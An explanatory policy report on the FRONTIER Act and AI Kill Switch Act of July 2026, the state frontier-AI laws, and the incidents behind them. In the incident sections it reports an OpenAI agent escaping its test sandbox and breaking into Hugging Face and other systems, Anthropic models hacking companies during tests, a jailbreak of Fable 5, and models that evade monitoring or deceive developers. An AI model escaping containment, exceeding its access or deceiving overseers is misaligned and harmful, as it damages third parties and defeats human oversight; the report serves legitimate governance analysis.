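# The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act: two bills on advanced AI introduced in Congress in July 2026

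## Rules for the most advanced AI before the bills of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills on the most powerful AI models, neither of which has become law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require developers to publish safety plans, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

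### Training compute, model weights and the off switch

Both bills identify the largest models by the amount of arithmetic used to make them. A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output. The model's training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. The most common threshold in American legislation is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need about 3,200 years to do that much arithmetic, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months.

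The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and it remains the reference point for most state bills, according to the think tank CSIS in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). A threshold based on training compute is practical because more compute has generally produced more capable models, and companies know roughly how much they will use in advance. Few companies can afford a training run of that size, so the threshold doesn't affect start-ups and university laboratories. California wrote this reasoning into SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The text, reproduced by the legislative archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

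A compute threshold is hard for outsiders to check because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. CSIS reports that the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three date from 2025, and the list is probably short more because figures are missing than because few such models exist. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better methods produce equally capable models with less compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, reportedly cost $6 million, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. The European Union set the threshold for its strictest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can designate models that fall below it.

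Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. If a developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send in requests over the internet, the developer performs every inference itself and can cut off one customer, disable one feature or stop the model for everybody. If it instead posts the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1, each person who downloads them has a complete working model. The developer can delete the original file, but it has no connection to the copies and could not obey an order to recall them. The same is true of stolen weights. A legal duty to shut a model down can therefore be fully effective for a hosted model, but for a released one it affects only the copies on the developer's own machines.

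### How a House bill becomes law

After a House member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees that handle its subject. Most bills get no further, because a committee is free to ignore them. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to send the bill to the full House. There it usually needs a simple majority. The Senate must then pass identical text, and a contested bill generally needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the final vote. The bill then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

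All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The current one ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill still unfinished then expires. To continue, its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress and start from the first step.

A federal law can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides state rules that conflict with it. Congress can go further by barring states from regulating a subject, even where their rules don't conflict with federal law. How much state law such a clause displaces depends on its wording. The FRONTIER Act contains one, which matters because three states had already passed laws on advanced AI by July 2026.

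### California's first attempt and its shutdown requirement

Governor Newsom vetoed the earliest of the state efforts, SB 1047, a California bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of compute. Their developers would have had to build in a way to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", give the state attorney general a written safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the veto message from the Office of the Governor of California (2024).

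The European Audiovisual Observatory explained that full shutdown, or the "kill switch", meant halting the training of a model, the model itself, and all versions derived from it that the developer controlled. The Los Angeles Times (2024), in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, likewise described a requirement that firms be able to turn off models they "directly control". The duty therefore did not cover copies of released weights on other people's machines.

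Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems, and he wanted any such law to rest on empirical evidence about where AI was heading. He did not cite the shutdown duty as a reason, though CSIS found that it had been one of the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived it.

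After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put their recommendations into law. The biggest change from the vetoed bill was in how demanding its duties were. In its analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 narrower than its predecessor and described transparency as its way of ensuring safety. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the complaint about covering only large models applies to it too. According to the bill's findings, smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and the state may then need another law.

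### The three state laws

New York and Illinois followed California closely. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite brought the act much closer to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths: a first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed both chambers almost unanimously in May 2026, CBS News reported in *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Governor JB Pritzker signed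 it on 6 July, seventeen days before the two federal bills were introduced.

All three laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

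The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in nearly identical words in SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

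- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm from information that the public could find in similar form elsewhere, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. All the harm must come from a single incident, so the definition excludes harm that builds up one user at a time, however large the total.

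Each law centers on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, what thresholds the company uses to judge a model dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must publish and follow the framework, and review it every year. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Developers must also release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played in them. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

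The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds instead of setting a required level of safety, and penalizes developers that break their published promises. A company could therefore write an undemanding framework and fully comply with it. The checks against this are public scrutiny and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of a leading model's weights would therefore not, by itself,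 require a report under any of the three laws if nobody had yet been harmed.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, their penalties and the role of outsiders:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in July 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
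| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

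Only large frontier developers face these penalties, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company liable, with annual revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the Illinois law requires an independent audit. Versions of both earlier bills had required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement before passage, according to CSIS. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The text that the state Senate passed gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars any auditor with a financial interest in the developer. The auditor has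 to assess compliance, but not whether the developer's safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Legislators in all three states expected Congress to act eventually. Each law allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The Illinois Senate's text also requires equivalent federal audits. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, under a clause reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

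### The gap in federal law

The federal government, by contrast, had moved away from regulation. Biden's 2023 order had directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models above the compute line, but President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). But an executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. Federal testing of new models before release depended on voluntary agreements between individual companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department.

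Pritzker blamed the inaction on politicians "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Crowell & Moring was more optimistic, arguing in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had by themselves created what was essentially a national framework. That is a fair description of the disclosure rules, since the few leading developers can hardly avoid doing business in all three states. But two of the three laws had yet to take effect, and a single act of Congress could displace them all. No federal statute required a developer to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident, and neither federal law nor any of the three state laws required it to keep the ability to shut a model down.

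## June and July 2026: the draft law and the incidents behind the bills

In the seven weeks before 23 July, the Trump administration asked AI developers for early access to their new models and forced one company to take two models offline. On 4 June two House members published a draft federal law on advanced AI.

### The executive order of 2 June

The administration began with voluntary agreements. On 5 May it announced that several leading developers would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY. President Trump planned a ceremony later that month, with technology executives present, to sign an executive order on early access. PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order* that he cancelled it because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June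 he signed a revised version without a ceremony.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review of new models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were in charge and had to devise classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the tests are secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, whereas it can check a compute threshold itself.

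A developer that joins the scheme can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. This is all optional for the company, since the order's deadlines bind only federal agencies and it gives them no authority to require a license, clearance or permit for new models. The order's scope is also narrow, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but thought it set up a substantial government system for testing models before release.

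Most of that system was still not public when the House bills were introduced. The Information reported on 27 July that the White House had sent developers draft standards for comment, but officials had published none by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. CAISI's director also left that month, three months after he started.

### The draft Great American AI Act

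On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft incorporated a dozen earlier bipartisan bills. Most of its pages dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The FRONTIER Act grew out of Title I's provisions on frontier models.

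Those provisions borrowed heavily from the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* kept the state laws' compute threshold and $500 million revenue line for large frontier developers. But it counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million in the previous calendar year. The state laws have no such minimum, so the draft would have exempted some small companies that must report incidents in California.

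Large developers would again have had to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, but the Commerce Department could have issued regulations on the risk thresholds and methods in it. The draft also required reports of more kinds of incident. A developer would have had 15 days to tell CAISI about any theft of a frontier model's weights, any loss of control or any failure of its risk controls, even if nobody had been hurt. If someone was in imminent danger, it would have had 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

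The draft set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and counted each day as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million, or 73 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million line. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident and audit reports and could also sue.

Twice a year, large developers would also have had to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by CAISI. Unlike Illinois's auditors, an IVO would have had to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, as well as checking compliance. The draft defined good enough as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is hard to make because there is no agreed way to weigh a model's usefulness against a small chance of mass death.

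A separate section protected whistleblowers. Employers could not dismiss, demote or harass employees or contractors for reporting what they reasonably believed to be a breach of any federal law on AI, whether to a regulator, Congress or their own managers. A worker who won a case could get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

The most disputed clause barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model of any size. Development meant everything a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and apply general laws such as consumer protection laws. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a document from Trahan's office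 listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would displace, along with a California law on disclosing training data.

The timing favored developers, because the bar on state laws would have started on enactment, while large developers would have had another year to publish a framework and hire an assessor. Those duties and the bar would have expired on the same day. For up to a year, neither the states nor the federal government would have required frameworks or audits, and the federal duties would have applied in full for only about two years unless Congress renewed them.

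The draft drew opposition within hours. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify blocking the states. The House Democrats' AI commission refused to support the draft, which its statement, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), said "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry and labor groups objected too, but it considered the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. The White House was another obstacle. Axios's *What's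 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described it as skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

### The export-control directive of 12 June

On 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used a much older kind of law to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

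The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

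Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If none can, the government's standard would halt nearly every new release. Three days later, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, called the facts murky.

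The legal basis was also uncertain. American export law requires a license to send certain technology abroad, and treats releasing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by private letter, without making a public rule. Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

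It was harder to say whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since the customer never receives the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, argued that Commerce had traditionally reserved the term "release" for handing over the technology itself, such as a program's source code, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. But the rules on releases inside the country exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

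Rozenshtein found the government's theory plausible for a model's weights, and arguably for particular dangerous answers, but less clearly for all use of the model. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to American technology, which suggests its members doubted existing law covered such access. A legal technology company with developers in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

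According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, though security experts thought this might be impossible. The officials settled for less, and on 26 June Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it dropped the license requirement altogether, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

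Anthropic had by then blocked the jailbreak. It had also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it had not needed such a review, S&P Global reported.

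The two sides had negotiated the settlement in private letters, so other developers still had no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government, as the Center for Data Innovation pointed out in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026). The think tank warned that companies might become less open about weaknesses in their models if disclosing them could lead to a recall.

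The affair also changed the circumstances in which developers decided whether to cooperate voluntarily. Near the end of June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organizations. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the models but agreed, and CAISI ran further safety tests before the general release about two weeks later. A White House official said the company had needed no permission, which was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline.

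Four House members from both parties asked Commerce to explain its legal authority. Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access to new models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic's position was similar. It objected to the directive because it followed no transparent process set by statute, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed earlier in June that governments be able to block dangerous models after mandatory third-party testing.

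### OpenAI's agent and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know who. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was one of its own AI agents, a program that uses models to carry out long tasks by itself.

OpenAI had been evaluating the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. The agent used two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. The agent escaped and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation. Developers sometimes test models without safeguards to learn what they can do, but this meant OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain the agent.

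Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, four days after the House bills were introduced. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company. Lau and colleagues describe the harm as unauthorized access to other companies' systems and mention no deaths or injuries. Without a death or injury, the loss of control did not by itself require a report under California's law, the only one of the three state laws then in force.

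In the Anthropic dispute in June, officials had worried about what outsiders might do with a public model. The July incident arose from a developer's own test, which involved a prototype that the public could not use, so restricting customers' access would not have prevented it. Similar intrusions came to light on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The next day a group of watchdog organizations and experts called on Congress to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

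### The bills of 21 and 23 July

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. The bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. The House draft had made such reporting compulsory.

Two days later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the same four colleagues who had released the draft with them. They kept the compute threshold but replaced the two classes of company with three, and measured companies by revenue and AI spending over 36 months instead of by one year's revenue. Under the draft, a laboratory with rich investors and few customers could have spent billions on training and still escaped the heavier duties. The sponsors also reserved the licensed assessors for the top class, very large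 developers, and narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk by requiring all the harm to come from one incident, as the state laws do.

The sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections. They kept preemption of state law, despite the criticism it had drawn in June.

Their most important addition to the draft was the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, which lets a federal official require a developer to restrict, suspend or shut down a model. Title I of the draft had given no official the power to stop a model. An assessor who found that a company's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk had up to seven days to refer it to the Attorney General, who could then ask a court to make the company comply. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act also provides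 for shutdown orders, but gives the power to a different department. Both pairs of sponsors also backed H.R. 9914, a July bill on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models.

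## What the FRONTIER Act would make developers publish, audit and report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts AI developers into three tiers and adds duties at each tier. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Developers in the second tier, which have more money, would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the department. The few developers in the top tier would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor.

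### The three tiers

As in the state laws, a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The two higher tiers depend on the finances of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
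| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both figures to enter a tier, and the 36-month period moves forward on the first day of each month. AI spending means the cost of developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The list does not include the cost of running finished models for customers.

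Suppose a company called Marlow has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months, it had $900 million in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development. Its spending is high enough for the top tier but its revenue is not, so Marlow is a large frontier developer. If it had spent the same amount but had only $40 million in revenue, it would fall to the bottom tier and would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

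Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, calls this a loophole because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. He would put a company in the top tier if it passed either threshold. The bill improves on the June draft, which placed no duties on companies with little revenue. Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, complained in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) that the draft missed laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence, which he recalled as having a $32 billion valuation and about 320 words on its website. Under the bill, such a laboratory would have to produce release and incident reports as soon as it began a large enough training run. Parshall expects the top tier to hold about five companies.

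The definition of an affiliate may create another gap because it covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it would leave out a parent company that owns a developer directly, along with the parent's revenue and spending.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This restriction assures smaller companies that only Congress could extend the law to them. The official would have to review the thresholds every two years and aim for levels that capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The review would have to consider more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, even though the official could not lower it. King wants the official to be able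 to move that threshold in either direction, while Parshall wants the official to be able to lower it but not raise it. King would also let a model qualify through its scores on tests, chosen by Commerce, of whether it could cause a catastrophe.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in nearly the same way as the state laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. As in the state laws, the incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The bill also has the same exclusions that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025)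 lists for California's SB 53, including one for harm caused by a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The bill differs from the state laws mainly in adding cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The state laws' cyberattack category covers attacks without human oversight, so it excludes a case where a criminal uses a model to write destructive software and then launches it himself. The FRONTIER Act would cover the model's help in making that software if the help was not publicly available and the potential damage was large enough.

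### Reports on new models

Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report would have to give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. It would also have to cover each assessment of catastrophic risk the developer made under its safety framework, the results, and how much outsiders were involved.

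A developer in the bottom tier doesn't need a framework, so it may have no such assessments to report. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the reports as covering a model's capabilities, but the bill doesn't list capabilities among the required contents. A small laboratory could apparently comply with a page of basic product information.

Release means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that a company uses only internally therefore never needs a transparency report. A released model needs a new report after a "substantial modification", a significant change in how the company offers the model that calls for reassessing catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include adding a feature and, more importantly, releasing the model's weights, which is irreversible.

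A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may delay publishing its report if it sends the report to Commerce by the time of that release. Early access for a few vetted organizations, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in June, could qualify if it came with such obligations.

The bill bans knowingly inaccurate statements in a transparency report, except those the company made reasonably and in good faith. The ban doesn't cover the safety framework or incident reports. The state laws more generally prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

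### Incident reports

All frontier developers would also have to report critical safety incidents. The bill lists the same four kinds as the state laws but drops the condition of injury or death from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, any unauthorized copying or alteration of them, and any loss of control of a model, so Commerce would learn of many more near misses. The other two kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

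A developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. If Marlow's engineers found proof at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an outsider had copied its model's weights, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the theft, even if nobody had yet used the copy. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours of discovering it. If the thief had threatened to use the model to disable a hospital that week, Marlow would have until Tuesday morning to tell the agency.

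The bill leaves unclear whether Marlow would then owe Commerce a report too. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, which mentions only law enforcement. This could mean that the 24-hour report replaces the 72-hour one. Commerce might then not hear about the most urgent incidents, even though the Commerce Secretary is the official who could suspend a model under the bill. Trahan's summary mentions no such exception, so the sponsors probably intended both reports.

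The bill also leaves "loss of control" undefined. Parshall reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, seems to agree, since she cited the July escape of OpenAI's agent as the kind of incident companies should have to disclose. But a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could have switched off at any time. Parshall wants the sponsors to settle the point in the bill's text.

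He also warns that fewer reports would not necessarily mean safer models. Pressure to avoid reportable escapes could lead a company to train a model that no longer tries to escape, or one that tries only when nobody is watching, and the number of reports would fall either way. The rule on deceptive models addresses part of this problem, but only if the developer catches the deception and it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

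An incident report would need to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Commerce could ask for more by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but the reporting provisions include no power to demand documents or testimony. Parshall contrasts this with aviation, where a confidential system collects reports of near misses and the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas when it investigates crashes. From January 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary of the incidents, without the companies' names.

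Members of the public, including a developer's own employees, could use the same confidential channel. However, it accepts reports of incidents, and a company's failure to follow its safety framework is not necessarily an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in a statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill would not protect employees who report incidents from being fired.

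### The safety framework and the yearly audit

Large and very large developers would have to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that applies to all their frontier models. It must explain how the company:

- draws on widely accepted standards and practices;
- sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them;
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
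- brings in third parties to assess the risk and the safeguards;
- protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- keeps the framework up to date and makes sure that staff carry it out.

The state laws require a framework to explain what safeguards the company applies when a model crosses a threshold, but the bill's list has no separate item for this. The omission looks accidental, because the bill's general definition of a framework includes reducing catastrophic risk and two items on the list refer to "such mitigation".

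Companies would have less freedom to write an undemanding framework than they have under the state laws, because Commerce would set minimum requirements by regulation. Trahan's summary says frameworks must comply with those regulations. But the section of the bill that requires companies to publish a framework doesn't mention them, and the penalties apply to violations of that section. A company that fell short of the regulations could therefore argue that it had broken no enforceable rule.

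The bill also doesn't forbid a company from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. The company must explain in its framework how it decides whether to release a model, and must then follow that framework, but the decision remains its own unless Commerce issues an emergency order. ARI objected that this leaves the decision to laboratories that have a strong incentive to release.

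As under the state laws, the company must review its framework every year and, after a significant change, publish its reasons within 30 days.

Once a year the company must also hire an independent auditor to report whether it has substantially complied with its framework. The auditor describes any material departures and the company's reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The company must let the auditor see unredacted documents and give it access to the staff and systems it needs, but can require it to read sensitive material on site and can restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

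These auditors would not need a license, and they would check only whether the company did what it promised. Very large developers would also have to hire licensed assessors to judge whether the promises were good enough. King defends the split on cost, because checking compliance takes much less work than judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate. Marlow would not need a licensed assessor to judge its safeguards under this split, even though its spending on AI exceeds the top tier's threshold. The third parties that assess safeguards under Marlow's own framework need no license.

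### Internal use, registration and redactions

Large and very large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models every three months, or on another schedule the department accepts. A company can use a powerful prototype for months before releasing it, and no transparency report would be due in that time. The summaries would be the department's regular source of information about these prototypes, at least for companies below the top tier.

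Developers in the upper two tiers would also have to register, by filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, before they could develop, release or operate a frontier model. The statement would list the company's names, offices and contacts. A private company would also have to identify everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years, while a public company would have to name only holders of at least 50 percent. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed. Registration would not be a permit, because the bill gives the department no power to reject a complete filing.

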